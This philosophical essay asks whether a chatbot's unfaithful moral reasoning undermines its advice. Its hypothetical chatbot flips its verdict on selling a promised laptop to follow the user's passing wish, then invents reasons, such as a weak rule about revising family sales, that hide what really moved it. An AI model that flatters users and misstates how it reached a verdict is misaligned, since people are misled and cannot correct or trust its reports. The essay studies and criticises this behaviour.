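Marshall Swain tried to keep both the causal theory and Lehrer's verdict by considering what would have happened without the cards. Without them, the lawyer could have believed in the client's innocence only if the wish that blocks the argument were absent, and the argument would then have produced the belief. Swain held that this connects the belief to the argument closely enough. Joseph Tolliver objected with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to swing. Had she somehow known the period but not measured the length, she could have calculated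 the length from the period. Swain's account therefore implies that she holds her belief about the length partly because of the period, although she reasoned only from the length to the period. Anyone who defends the chatbot by saying that the promise would have led it to the same verdict anyway faces a similar problem, because what would have produced the verdict in other circumstances may not be what actually produced it.

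Bondy and Carter partly agree with Lehrer. In their simplified version of the case, a lawyer has good evidence of her client's innocence and sees, by careful reasoning, that it is good, but brain scientists have made it impossible for any such evidence to affect what she believes about the client. Bondy and Carter argue that she has still drawn the inference, and that drawing an inference from premises one believes is enough to base a belief on them. They consider her belief justified. They are less sure that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, because he could so easily have turned over a different card.

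This last point counts against the chatbot, because a different aside would have reversed its verdict. So even on one of the more generous readings of Lehrer's case, the verdict has a good argument for it but does not count as knowledge.

The dispute is only about the lawyer's belief. All sides accept that the argument shows the client is innocent, because Lehrer stipulates it. A judge who can follow the argument has the same grounds for acquittal whether the lawyer trusts logic or tarot. The laptop case is similar if the user has a steady income. If he learns about the aside, he may conclude that the chatbot's verdict was badly founded, but his promise, the lack of a release from it and the small loss still support that verdict as well as they did before.

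However, the cards only prompt the lawyer to look at the evidence again, and he then assesses it competently, so they do not affect the quality of his argument. The chatbot's aside does seem to have affected the quality of its argument. When the user wanted the extra hundred, the chatbot came up with the argument that relatives may revise a sale until money changes hands, which is much weaker than the argument for keeping the promise.

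### When the cause picks the argument

According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, a person rationalizes when some factor, such as self-interest, leads them to favour a conclusion for which it is little or no evidence, and then biases their search for a justification. The resulting justification doesn't mention that factor. In their example, Dana buys a newspaper and receives a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't count shouldn't sell newspapers, that last week's paper was wet, and that everyone keeps extra change. If she had watched another customer pocket the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

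Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often harmless. Someone reading a study in which ice-cream manufacturers claim that ice cream adds three years to life may reasonably assume that it has a flaw and look for one. That reader is biased too, but with good reason. But Dana's wish for the money is no evidence that it would be right to keep it, and it makes her willing to accept weaker excuses.

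Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests:

- **Test A:** If the stated justifications had not been available, the person would have stayed about as confident, either finding another justification or giving up on finding one.
- **Test B:** If the person had not favoured the conclusion, those justifications would not have seemed good enough to support that degree of confidence.

Researchers could run these tests on a model, using the share of runs that give a verdict as a rough measure of confidence. Suppose that, with the aside about feeling better, the chatbot says in 90 of 100 runs that breaking the promise would be wrong. Test A uses the earlier version that keeps the aside but adds a release. If the chatbot still condemns breaking the promise in about 90 runs, but now gives a new reason, that suggests rationalization. For Test B, the researchers remove the aside, show the chatbot its own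 three premises and ask whether they establish the verdict. If it agrees in only 40 runs, that also suggests rationalization.

The two conversations in the original example don't count as Test B, because the second contains the opposite preference. A run with neither preference might show that the argument for keeping the promise holds up well and that only the argument for selling to the stranger depended on a preference.

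Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the tests as symptoms of rationalization, not as its definition. Test A can miss someone who rationalizes but still gives up a conclusion when no halfway plausible defence turns up. Test B misses the habitual rationalizer who happens to find an excellent argument. In milder cases, a person who would have leaned slightly towards a conclusion anyway, and whose bias makes them moderately confident, is not quite a rationalizer in the full sense. A chatbot that weighed the promise fairly and let the aside break a near tie would be in much the same position.

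### Can a model be sincere enough to rationalize?

Schwitzgebel and Ellis hold that someone who rationalizes must accept, at least weakly and for the moment, that the stated reasons support the conclusion, so a deliberate lie is not a rationalization. It is unclear whether a language model accepts anything in this sense, but a researcher can test whether it behaves as people do when they accept a claim. Someone who accepts that relatives may revise a sale until money changes hands will also admit that the uncle could have backed out. A researcher could continue the second conversation by asking the chatbot whether the uncle was free to do so. If it said no, it would seem to have used the rule only to reach one verdict. If it said yes, that would be some evidence of acceptance, though it might only be staying consistent with its earlier text. People also like to stick to their first answer,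 so that habit alone hardly rules out sincerity.

D'Cruz, in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, doubts that rationalizers are sincere. He imagines Fred, who responds to a journal's detailed rejection of his paper by deciding that his work is too unorthodox and the reviewers too lazy. On D'Cruz's account, Fred only pretends to investigate whether the paper is good. He aims for a story that sounds plausible, and may know that it doesn't establish his conclusion. D'Cruz compares people like Fred to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who misleads an audience about what he is doing. Pretending requires an aim, just as accepting requires an attitude, so although this may sound like a description of a text generator, we still have to ask whether the model has either.

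If the model has neither, its argument is unfaithful but isn't rationalization in any sense that requires a mind. This matters less than one might expect to a person taking the model's advice. An unmentioned factor can influence which reasons an arguer gives, whether or not the arguer sincerely accepts them, and most of the harm comes from that influence.

### What rationalization costs

The most obvious problem with rationalization is overconfidence. Someone who looks only for support for a belief will usually find it, and may then hold the belief more firmly than the evidence warrants, even if it is true. When a chatbot rationalizes, the user acts on that overconfidence.

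Rationalization also blocks the exchange of reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that when people honestly say why they believe something, a listener can criticize both the conclusion and their grounds for it. A listener with no view about tomorrow's stock market can still tell you that a prediction by a man on television is a poor reason to expect a rise. If the stated reason didn't produce the belief, refuting it won't change the belief. Suppose the user objects that $100 is two weeks' food for him. A chatbot that was relying on premise (3) should now reconsider. One that was following the aside will drop the premise and write that the uncle would be hurt, or that trust within a family is worth more than money. The user can keep refuting its reasons without ever addressing the aside that produced the verdict.

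Self-criticism fails in the same way. A person who examines their reasons will examine the ones they have told themselves and miss the real cause. Similarly, if asked to double-check its argument, the chatbot may correctly confirm that the three premises support the conclusion, but it will still not mention the aside.

In a shorter version of their argument, Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that a person's real reasons are a kind of evidence. If a consideration moves someone as sensible as you, that is some indication that it ought to move you too. A user who reads that the lack of a release decided the matter may therefore give the release more weight. If the lack of a release played no part in the decision, the user has made that adjustment on the basis of false evidence.

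A rationalized belief can later serve as a premise in honest reasoning. After convincing herself that she could keep the $20, Dana sees Julio keep extra change at a café and infers that he may keep it, since the cases are alike. She has no stake in Julio's change, and her stated reason is her real one. The user could similarly adopt the rule that relatives may revise a sale until money changes hands and apply it in good faith to a cousin's car, and checking whether that justification was faithful would not reveal that the rule is bad.

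People spot rationalization more easily in others than in themselves, and two people who suspect each other of it can gradually lose trust in each other. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that quickly accusing someone of rationalizing may itself be a rationalization, a convenient excuse for ignoring what they say. A user who dislikes a chatbot's verdict could likewise use the chatbot's reputation for unfaithful reasoning as an excuse to dismiss the verdict.

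### What its defenders say

Schwitzgebel and Ellis also consider several defences. One, close to the merits reply, is that it doesn't matter why philosophers hold their views, because their colleagues will reject the bad arguments and keep the good ones. The structure of benzene famously came to a chemist in a dream, and this didn't count against the theory once he could defend it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis answer that the quality of an argument is hard to judge in ethics, and that members of a community may all be biased in the same direction. Premise (1) of the laptop argument can't be tested in a laboratory the way a proposed chemical structure can.

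Another defence of rationalization is that a community needs stubborn advocates to make the best case for unpopular views. This works when the audience hears more than one advocate. A chatbot that chooses its side based on a user's passing remark argues for what each user already wants, and the user doesn't hear the other side in that conversation.

Intuition can also justify looking for new arguments for a conclusion. Most people are rightly certain that surgeons may not kill an unwilling person for her organs, even to save five others, and if their first argument for this fails, they may reasonably look for a better one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis agree, but they don't count this as rationalization, because a trustworthy intuition is good evidence for the conclusion. They also point out that a person can simply say the conclusion seems right and that such impressions are reliable in such cases.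 Others can then question that reliability.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman gives the most ambitious defence of rationalization in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). In Cushman's sense, people rationalize when they act first and then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, which they often adopt. In one experiment, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had picked Greece began to like Greece more. Cushman argues that this tendency is useful, even though it looks like a mistake here, because instinct, habit and social norms guide much of what we do and contain information that our conscious reasoning lacks. For example, an infant backs away from a ledge by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If it then infers that it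 moved because it believed they were, it is wrong about its reason but has acquired a true belief about heights.

A chatbot's training might give it useful dispositions of this sort, which it could put into words only afterwards. For example, millions of human conversations might have given it a sensitivity to broken promises that no stated rule captures. An argument written after the verdict could then reveal real moral information, even if it misdescribed how the chatbot reached the verdict. But this defence depends on what the disposition reflects. An infant's fear of ledges reflects a real danger. If the verdict came instead from a tendency to agree with users, which reflects what they like to hear, the reader may learn nothing about promises from an argument built on it. Cushman's theory is also mainly about actions and deals only briefly with rationalizing beliefs, and a moral verdict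 is closer to a belief.

### People do it too

The human evidence suggests a direct argument for treating models no more harshly than people:

(1) People often give reasons that did not move them.

(2) We still weigh their arguments on the merits, and we are right to.

(3) Models that give unfaithful reasons are no different in any way that matters here.

So we should weigh models' arguments on the merits as well.

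Premise (1) has plenty of support. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, reviews a well-known study by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared stockings laid out in a row. They chose the stockings at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left, but explained their choices by the knit, weave or workmanship. A study that Schwitzgebel and Ellis discuss is closer to the laptop case. Participants assessed college applicants, some with good test scores and poor school records and others the reverse. Those who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to give more importance to whichever of the two was a Black applicant's weak point. Like the chatbot, they seem to have changed the standard to suit the verdict.

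Training in ethics doesn't seem to do much to prevent rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people, and found that the order of the dilemmas swayed the philosophers' judgments as much as everyone else's. Afterwards, the philosophers were at least as likely as the others to endorse general principles that made those judgments look reasonable. But nobody knows how common rationalization is in everyday life, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis say there is no straightforward way to measure it, so it would be rash to claim that models rationalize more or less than people do.

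As for premise (2), Ambardekar describes a detective who suspects a butler but does not know what first made him suspicious. He re-examines the evidence rather than his motives and discovers that the butler's employer planted some of it. He corrects his mistake without finding out what caused it. Someone who hears an argument can likewise assess it without knowing what motivated the speaker. Immanuel Kant argued that women and servants should not vote because their existence is "only inherence". Readers can see that this is a bad argument without settling whether prejudice led him to it.

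Ambardekar pairs this detective with another, whose hatred of the butler's race distorts his view of the evidence each time he returns to it. Checking an argument on its merits works only if the checker doesn't share the bias that produced it. This is often true when people rationalize. Dana wants the $20, but the newspaper seller doesn't want her to have it and would see through her excuses at once. In the laptop case, the user's own wish tipped the verdict, and the user also has to judge the argument, so he is the reader least likely to notice what is wrong with it. This is the most serious weakness in premise (3), although it applies only to models that lean towards what the user wants. People have flattering friends too, but they usually also know someone who will disagree with them.

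Language models can also argue either side more easily than most people can. Dana had only the excuses that came to mind, and some people give up a conclusion when they can find no respectable argument for it. Knowledge and skill make such arguments easier to find, which is one reason Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that experts may rationalize more. A language model can produce a fluent case for nearly any verdict on an everyday dilemma, as GPT-4o did for both options in Landes and colleagues' experiment. Its ability to find an argument is therefore poor evidence that the verdict is right, though any particular argument may still be a good one.

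Scale also matters, because one model advises a great many people. A bias in its verdicts repeats across all their conversations, but each user sees only one. A rationalizing uncle misleads only his family, and they soon learn what he is like. Listeners can also often guess what is distorting a person's reasoning, because they know what that person stands to gain. The chatbot has no use for the laptop or the $100, so it has no obvious motive for the user to suspect.

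People are answerable for their advice in a way that a chatbot is not. If a friend tells you to sell to the stranger and your uncle stops speaking to you, you can go back to the friend, who may be embarrassed, may apologize and will probably be more careful next time. Expecting that conversation gives the friend a reason to offer advice they can defend later. The chatbot risks no embarrassment, and its developer may have replaced it by the time your uncle finds out.

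Models are, however, easier to hold to account than people in one respect. Researchers can remove one remark and ask a model the same question again without it remembering the first time, which they can't do with a person. These tests alone can't establish what happened in one user's conversation, but researchers can use them to measure how often remarks of that kind change the verdict.

Part of the parity argument still holds despite these differences. An argument is as good as its premises and its logic, whether a person or a model wrote it, so the user should not ignore the three premises. But the parity argument doesn't show that he should rely on the chatbot's verdict where he can't check them. We don't trust people in that way either. Once the newspaper seller has heard Dana's excuses, he might accept that his papers were wet last week, but he would be unwise to trust her to count the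 change.

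## The genetic fallacy and its limits

A user who learns that his aside affected the chatbot's verdict may want to reject its argument too. Logic textbooks call this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry emphasized this when Western countries later considered similar bans. But smoking would be just as harmful if the Nazi party had never existed.

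People can also mistake a good origin for evidence that a position is right. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't show that the position is wrong. If she had taken it even though it badly hurt her campaign, people might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't show that the position was right.

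### The name and its neighbours

People criticized beliefs for their origins long before anyone called this a fallacy. Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), cites the ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. He implied that the Greeks pictured their gods as human only because they were human themselves. This explanation is embarrassing, but it leaves open whether the gods do look human.

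In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* and complained of a "fallacy of genetic interpretation", by which he meant substituting psychology for logic. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel usually get credit for the modern term, which appeared in their 1934 logic textbook. Srinivasan points out that they had two errors in mind. One is assuming that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as some early theorists did when they imagined an original social contract. The other is assuming that the history of a science or an institution can replace an analysis of its logical structure. The term now covers beliefs of every kind. Klement found that textbooks disagree about whether the fallacy includes praising a belief for its origin or only condemning it.

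An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim instead of the claim. It often overlaps with the genetic fallacy, and some textbooks classify one as a type of the other, but each can occur alone. Someone who dismisses a theory because it came from a dream commits the genetic fallacy without attacking anyone. A patient who ignores advice to lose weight because his doctor is also overweight makes an ad hominem argument, but he isn't objecting to how the doctor arrived at the advice.

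In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he says so because he is a man. Lewis compared this to studying a man's psychology to decide whether his belief in his large bank balance is wishful thinking, when the only way to find out is to check his sums. If the sums turn out wrong, his wishes may then explain the mistake.

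The user would commit Bulverism by saying "it only told me that because it's built to please me" without examining the three premises. Once the user has shown that relatives can't simply revise a promised sale, it is not Bulverism to suggest that a wish for the extra hundred explains why the chatbot claimed they could.

### Discovery and justification

The usual account of why origins don't matter comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he distinguished the context of discovery, or how someone arrives at a claim, from the context of justification, or how the evidence supports it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) explains the distinction with Reichenbach's example of a physicist who finds a new theorem and then presents it to the public in a form reconstructed to show how the facts support it. How the physicist found the theorem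 is a question for psychologists and historians, and the answer doesn't settle whether the theorem is justified.

Reichenbach wrote the book in Istanbul after being dismissed from a post in Berlin, while the Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his. Srinivasan remarks that if Reichenbach was right, this background has no philosophical interest.

Reichenbach didn't expect the reconstruction to resemble the discovery. He thought that the way people actually make inferences was "strange and obscure" and rarely looked like formal logic. A published proof may therefore be a poor record of how a mathematician found it, but mathematicians accept this because they don't read proofs as accounts of discovery. According to the merits reply, users should read the chatbot's three premises in the same way. But chatbot users have no settled convention for this, so they could take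 "Your uncle has not released you, so it would be wrong" as either a justification or a report of what produced the model's answer.

### The merits reply, premise by premise

Applied to unfaithful arguments, the distinction gives the merits reply:

(1) Whether an argument is sound depends only on its form and on the truth of its premises.

Normally, how an argument's text was produced is not part of the argument's form and does not make its premises true or false.

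(3) So unfaithfulness does not by itself make an argument unsound.

Premise (1) restates the definition of soundness. Premise (2) holds in the laptop case because the source of the argument can't change facts that were in place before the user read it. He could receive the same argument from a friend who weighed the promise honestly, from the chatbot that followed his aside, or from an old logic exercise that happens to involve an uncle and a laptop. In all three cases, his bank balance would be the same and his uncle still wouldn't have released him from the promise.

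An argument's source might still matter if it affects what the words mean. Klement notes that, on many current theories, a word's causal history helps determine its content, so one could doubt whether "promise" means anything when it comes from a model that has never made one. But the user can avoid this problem by restating the argument himself. He has made promises, so "promise" has its usual meaning when he uses it, and he can ask whether the premises are true in that sense.

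Boudry presents a different challenge. He holds that a belief's origin is irrelevant to its truth only if the belief has an independent justification, and he denies that there is any principled line between the reasons for a belief and its causes. A reader who commented on his post objected that a belief's origin never changes whether the belief is true, whatever its justification, and can only change how reasonable it is to hold. The reader is right, and the correction makes the merits reply easier to defend, because that reply is about soundness, which doesn't depend on what anyone has reason to believe.

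The argument therefore succeeds for the chatbot's original three premises. But the word "normally" in premise (2) allows exceptions, and one of them is common in moral advice.

### When a premise is about the speaker

Some claims are about their own origins. Klement gives the example of the belief "this very belief came from perception", which its causal history could show to be false. Epstein (2010), in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, adds less obvious cases. A mark is a footprint only if a foot made it, so calling it a footprint is partly a claim about the past. Wesley Salmon, whose definition of the genetic fallacy Epstein considers the most influential, also accepted that origins are relevant to such claims.

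Advisers often make such claims. Suppose the chatbot had given this argument instead:

I weighed your promise against the extra $100, ignoring what you would like to do, and concluded that breaking the promise would be wrong.

(2) Any conclusion I reach in that way is correct.

So breaking the promise is wrong.

This argument is valid, but its first premise is false because the user's wish changed the verdict. The argument is therefore unsound, even if he has a steady income and can easily afford to lose the $100. It fails by the merits reply's own standard, because the hidden cause makes a premise false.

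Whether the chatbot's account of its reasoning is true depends largely on the wording. If the promise and the aside both contributed to the verdict and neither was enough alone, then "I took your promise into account" is true but "your promise decided the matter" is false. If each would have been enough alone, the chatbot could truthfully write that the promise was enough for its verdict, but not that it had ignored the user's wishes.

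The claim that the chatbot's conclusions are always correct is also far too strong. Weakening it to "usually correct" gives a kind of argument that Klement defends: a belief came from a certain process, that process produces far more true beliefs than false ones, so the belief is probably true. Reasoning from a belief's origin in this way isn't a fallacy. But anyone who does so must also accept criticism based on origins, because the argument fails if the belief came from some other process. Its conclusion may still be true.

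A defender of the merits reply could answer that "I weighed both sides" usually adds nothing to the argument. If the user crosses it out, the promise, the lack of a release and the small loss still support the verdict. That is a good answer when the chatbot has also given those premises, but a weaker one when two serious considerations conflict. Suppose the uncle needs the laptop to apply for jobs, the user needs the extra $100 for a car repair, and the chatbot writes that it has weighed both needs and found the uncle's greater. Without the report of the weighing, the argument gives no reason to rank one need above the other.

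The defender might then replace the report with "your uncle's need is greater than yours". This claim isn't about the chatbot, so the aside can't make it false. But the user still needs a reason to believe it, and his only reason was the weighing he has just learned to distrust.

### When the argument leaves something out

Adding a premise to a valid argument can never make it invalid, but it can undermine an argument that makes its conclusion only probable. In Klement's example, you see a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and infer that he will buy something. Then you notice that he is wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. Everything you saw before is still true, but it no longer supports your conclusion.

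Most moral advice is fragile in this way. Suppose the chatbot writes that the user promised, that his uncle is family and that $100 isn't much, so selling to the stranger would probably be wrong. But the user also mentioned that his uncle bought a new laptop last week and is taking the old one only as a favour. That fact greatly weakens the case for keeping the promise. If the chatbot left it out because the user wanted to keep the promise, the hidden cause has made the argument worse, even though all the stated premises are true.

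How an adviser selects considerations also affects what a list of them can show. Suppose that eight equally important considerations bear on a decision, and that an adviser mentions three, all in favour of keeping a promise. If the adviser picked them at random, the chance of getting such a list would be 1 in 14 if the eight were evenly split, and 5 in 8 if seven favoured keeping the promise. The list is almost nine times as likely in the second case, so it is good evidence that most of the considerations favour keeping the promise. An adviser who looked only for considerations on that side would produce such a list in either case, so the list would be no evidence of the overall balance, even though each item on it was true.

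An investigation can miss important evidence without any dishonesty. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), an essay about when the source of an idea matters, describes drug company scientists who carefully show that a new drug doesn't have the side effect most likely to make it fail. Because they put nearly all their effort into that one question, they may miss a side effect that nobody thought to look for.

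Epstein sets out a dilemma for critics who attack a social practice for its ugly past, and the merits reply can use it here. If the practice is harmless now, its past is irrelevant. If it is still harmful, the critics can point to the present harm, so its past is redundant. Similarly, if the chatbot left out something important, the user should say what it was, and if it didn't, he has no grounds for complaint.

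This is a fair demand on a user who can see all the relevant considerations. But Epstein grants that history can be useful evidence when there is little present evidence, and a user who doesn't know what the chatbot omitted is in that position. Learning about the aside gives him a reason to look for omissions, and suggests looking among the considerations in favour of selling to the stranger.

Making the argument deductive doesn't solve the problem. If the chatbot relies on its original rule about promises, its conclusion follows regardless of any further facts. But the uncle's new laptop may show that the rule needs another exception, for promises that the other person no longer cares about. The omitted fact is then a reason to doubt a premise rather than the inference.

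### When a claim has only its source behind it

If you have a proof that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter whether you first came to believe it while drunk or because of a bet. Boudry contrasts this with the case of a friend who claims that the CIA is tapping his phone. If you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously, although the CIA could still be listening. Ouija boards are similar. People at a séance see a cup spell out words and think a spirit is moving it, but their own tiny, unnoticed muscle movements are enough to explain it. The moving cup was their evidence for the spirit, so once they accept this explanation, they have little reason left to believe in the spirit.

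Yudkowsky also thinks that an idea's source hardly matters when there is enough clear evidence, but that people have to consider it when there isn't. For example, someone who can't analyse a chess position may trust a move by the computer Deep Blue because they know how its program searches. Yudkowsky repeats Hal Finney's suggestion to call a correct appeal to a claim's origins the "genetic heuristic".

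If a chatbot answers only "that would be wrong", the user's only reason to believe it is that the chatbot said so, and he is right to ask where the verdict came from. Premises in a long argument can have the same weakness. Suppose the chatbot adds that most people in the uncle's position would feel betrayed. If the user cannot check this, he has only the chatbot's word for it, however good the rest of the argument is. He can still confirm from memory that he made the promise, so he may need to consider the source for one premise but not for another.

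Srinivasan doubts that critics can generally show that a belief is unjustified by pointing to its origin. She thinks their best argument is that the belief is unsafe, meaning that the method behind it could easily have produced a false belief. But the critics must say what the method was. They might claim that a feminist simply believes what her education taught her, while she replies that she has reflected on women's experiences. According to Srinivasan, any way of deciding between these descriptions depends on the beliefs in dispute.

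The laptop case is easier. The chatbot gave opposite verdicts on the same facts, so one of them was false, and a critic can point this out without knowing which. A defender could still claim that the chatbot followed the promise in one conversation and the aside in the other. Testing the chatbot without any aside could support this claim.

### What a bad origin and a bad argument leave open

None of these exceptions shows that the chatbot's verdict is false. Ward considers a man with paranoid schizophrenia who claims that someone is watching him. A critic concludes from his illness that nobody is. The critic could make the argument valid by adding that all claims caused by paranoia are false, but that premise is false. People who are worried about the man may well be watching him. Inferring that a verdict is false because an aside produced it requires an equally implausible premise.

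Klement explains that a claim's origin counts against its truth only if the process behind it is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Most bad methods are just haphazard. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time. A chatbot that always sides with the user is no less reliable than that if users with the same facts are evenly divided in what they want. But suppose that 80 of every 100 people who ask about breaking a promise want to break one that they ought to keep. The chatbot would be wrong in those 80 cases, so learning that it follows users' wishes would be evidence against its verdicts.

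Klement lists "A 'Limited' Defense of the Genetic Fallacy" (1993), by the philosopher Margaret Crouch, among six earlier partial defences of such reasoning. He also reports a similar idea from a 1991 paper of hers. Crouch suggested there that some feminist authors might be read as claiming that men often form beliefs in male-biased ways, and that these ways usually lead to false beliefs. If both claims were true, the origin of such a belief would be evidence against it. Crouch thought the argument had serious problems. A version about chatbots would need data on how often their flattering verdicts are wrong.

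It is also a mistake to reject a verdict because one argument for it fails. Logicians call this the argument from fallacy, or the fallacist's fallacy. A sound argument guarantees a true conclusion, but it doesn't follow that an unsound argument has a false one. The chatbot's claim that relatives may revise a sale until money changes hands is a poor defence of taking the $300, but taking it may still be acceptable if the uncle no longer wants the laptop and would be relieved to get out of the deal. A failed argument can be weak evidence against its conclusion if a capable arguer searched hard for a good argument and found nothing better, though a single answer from a chatbot is hardly a thorough search.

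The merits reply shows that the aside doesn't by itself make the original three-premise argument unsound, but not that the user may ignore where the argument came from. Lewis's advice to check the sums is excellent for a man with one page of accounts. But if he has 300 pages and time to check only ten, he should care whether his bookkeeper had a reason to inflate the figures, even though the bookkeeper's motives can't change how much money is in the bank. The merits reply would justify ignoring the argument's origin only if the user could tell, without relying on the chatbot, whether the argument's premises are true and whether it leaves out anything important. He can do this for the size of his loss, but hardly for a general rule about when promises may be broken.

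## Taking a moral verdict on trust

A user who cannot check a moral premise himself may have only the chatbot's word for it. Philosophers call a speaker's word testimony when a listener treats it as a reason to believe what the speaker says. Most people know their date of birth only through testimony.

### Why we may believe what people tell us

A person can learn from a speaker without taking the speaker's word. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, a paper on AI moral advisers, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai imagine Rahij and Sonja deciding whether to go for a walk when Rahij notices that it has started to rain. If he tells Sonja and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks, he only inspires her to find out for herself. She ends up with the same belief either way, but it depends on Rahij's trustworthiness only if she takes his word.

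Philosophers disagree about why deferring can justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* begins with reductionists, who hold that a listener needs evidence that the speaker is reliable, and that this evidence can't ultimately rest on more testimony. On this view, you may believe a sports reporter about last night's score because she has been right before. Some reductionists require only evidence that people in general tell the truth. But people are much more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics, so others require evidence that the particular speaker is reliable on the particular subject. That requirement seems too strict for three-year-olds, who learn from their parents without checking their record.

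Non-reductionists, who follow the philosopher Thomas Reid, think we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt (a "defeater"). This view allows the three-year-old to learn, but it may also permit too many beliefs. Suppose aliens drop a notebook that seems to report, in English, that tigers ate their friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the report, but it would be odd to believe it.

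On the assurance view, a friend who tells you something invites you to trust her and gives you a kind of guarantee as well as evidence. A guarantee has to be intentional, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence even if someone left it by accident. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears your friend say that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend guaranteed nothing to Evelyn, yet Evelyn seems to have as good a reason as you do to believe it.

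These accounts disagree about whether the user may believe the chatbot before he learns that his aside affected its verdict. A reductionist would ask about the chatbot's record, a non-reductionist would let him believe it, and a defender of the assurance view would ask whether a chatbot can guarantee anything. They disagree less once he learns that a different aside would have reversed the verdict. The reductionist would treat this as evidence that the chatbot is unreliable, and the non-reductionist would treat it as a defeater. On the assurance view, a guarantee that changes with the listener's wishes gives him little reason to believe the verdict.

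### Two claims in one answer

Suppose the chatbot writes, "It would be wrong to break the promise, and I concluded this because your uncle has not released you." It has made one claim about the promise and another about how it reached its verdict. If the aside produced the verdict, the second claim is false, but breaking the promise may still be wrong.

If a model misstates how it reached a moral verdict, how much the user should doubt the verdict depends on what actually produced it. Suppose a friend recommends a restaurant and says she ate there last week, but you find out she has never been. If she was repeating the opinion of a critic whose taste you share, the food is probably good even though she lied. If she told the same lie because her cousin owns the place, you have lost most of your reason to go.

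The chatbot resembles the friend with the cousin. Its verdict came from the user's own wish, which is not evidence of what he owes his uncle. If the verdict had come from an unstated but sensible consideration, such as the fact that the uncle had already given away his old computer, the chatbot's explanation of how it reached the verdict would have been just as false, but the user would have had much less reason to worry.

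### The trust objection, premise by premise

The trust objection says that the user has lost his grounds for relying on the chatbot:

(1) To rely on a verdict he cannot check, the user needs grounds for thinking the chatbot reliable on such questions.

(2) The stated reasons served as those grounds.

(3) The stated reasons did not produce the verdict.

(4) So they show nothing about how the chatbot reached this verdict, or how it will reach the next one.

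So the user has no grounds for relying on the verdict.

The part about the next verdict is easy to test. The chatbot's argument included the rule that breaking a promise is wrong unless the other person releases you or keeping it would require a serious sacrifice. Suppose the user has also promised to help his sister move house on Saturday, and friends then invite him to the beach. Missing the beach is not a serious sacrifice. He asks whether it would be wrong to skip the move, and again reveals what he would like to do.

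| The user's situation | Answer if the chatbot follows its stated rule | Answer if it follows the user's wish |
|---|---|---|
| His sister is counting on him, and he would like to help | Wrong to skip it | Wrong to skip it |
| His sister is counting on him, and he would like to go to the beach | Wrong to skip it | Not wrong |
| His sister has released him, and he would like to help | Not wrong | Wrong to skip it |
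| His sister has released him, and he would like to go to the beach | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The chatbot's answers match the rule's whenever the user wants to do what the rule requires, or wants to do something else and is free to. Such a user could consult the chatbot for months and think it was applying the rule. The chatbot would depart from the rule in only two cases. The first is when he still wants to keep a promise after being released from it, which would do little harm. The second is more serious, because he most needs good advice when he is tempted to let someone down.

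The table assumes that the wish alone settles the verdict. If the promise also counted and the aside only decided a close case, premise (3) would be an exaggeration. The stated rule would then still predict the chatbot's answers in lopsided cases, such as when the sister had nobody else to help carry a piano.

Even if premise (3) is entirely true, "nothing" in step (4) is too strong. By mentioning the lack of a release rather than, say, the colour of the laptop, the chatbot gave some evidence that it can recognise a relevant consideration. But it could recognise a consideration without basing its verdict on it, so its stated reasons are very poor evidence of how it uses that ability.

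Non-reductionists reject premise (1) because they think a listener may believe a speaker without any evidence of reliability. But the objection requires only the weaker premise that someone who has found a reason to doubt a source needs grounds for continuing to rely on it. Non-reductionists accept this premise. It applies only to users who have discovered the problem, so on the non-reductionist view, a user who never discovers it may reasonably go on believing a verdict that a change of mood would have reversed.

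Premise (2) is the easiest to deny. Some people who follow a chatbot's moral advice may barely read its reasons and rely instead on its reputation or on how well its earlier advice turned out. If those other grounds are good, finding that the chatbot's reasons are unfaithful gives these people less cause to doubt the advice.

### When a good record is enough

A speaker can deserve trust without giving reasons for what it says. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) discuss the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. Someone who has watched it get this right hundreds of times can conclude from a squawk that something red is in view, even though the parrot has no reasons that it could report, faithfully or unfaithfully.

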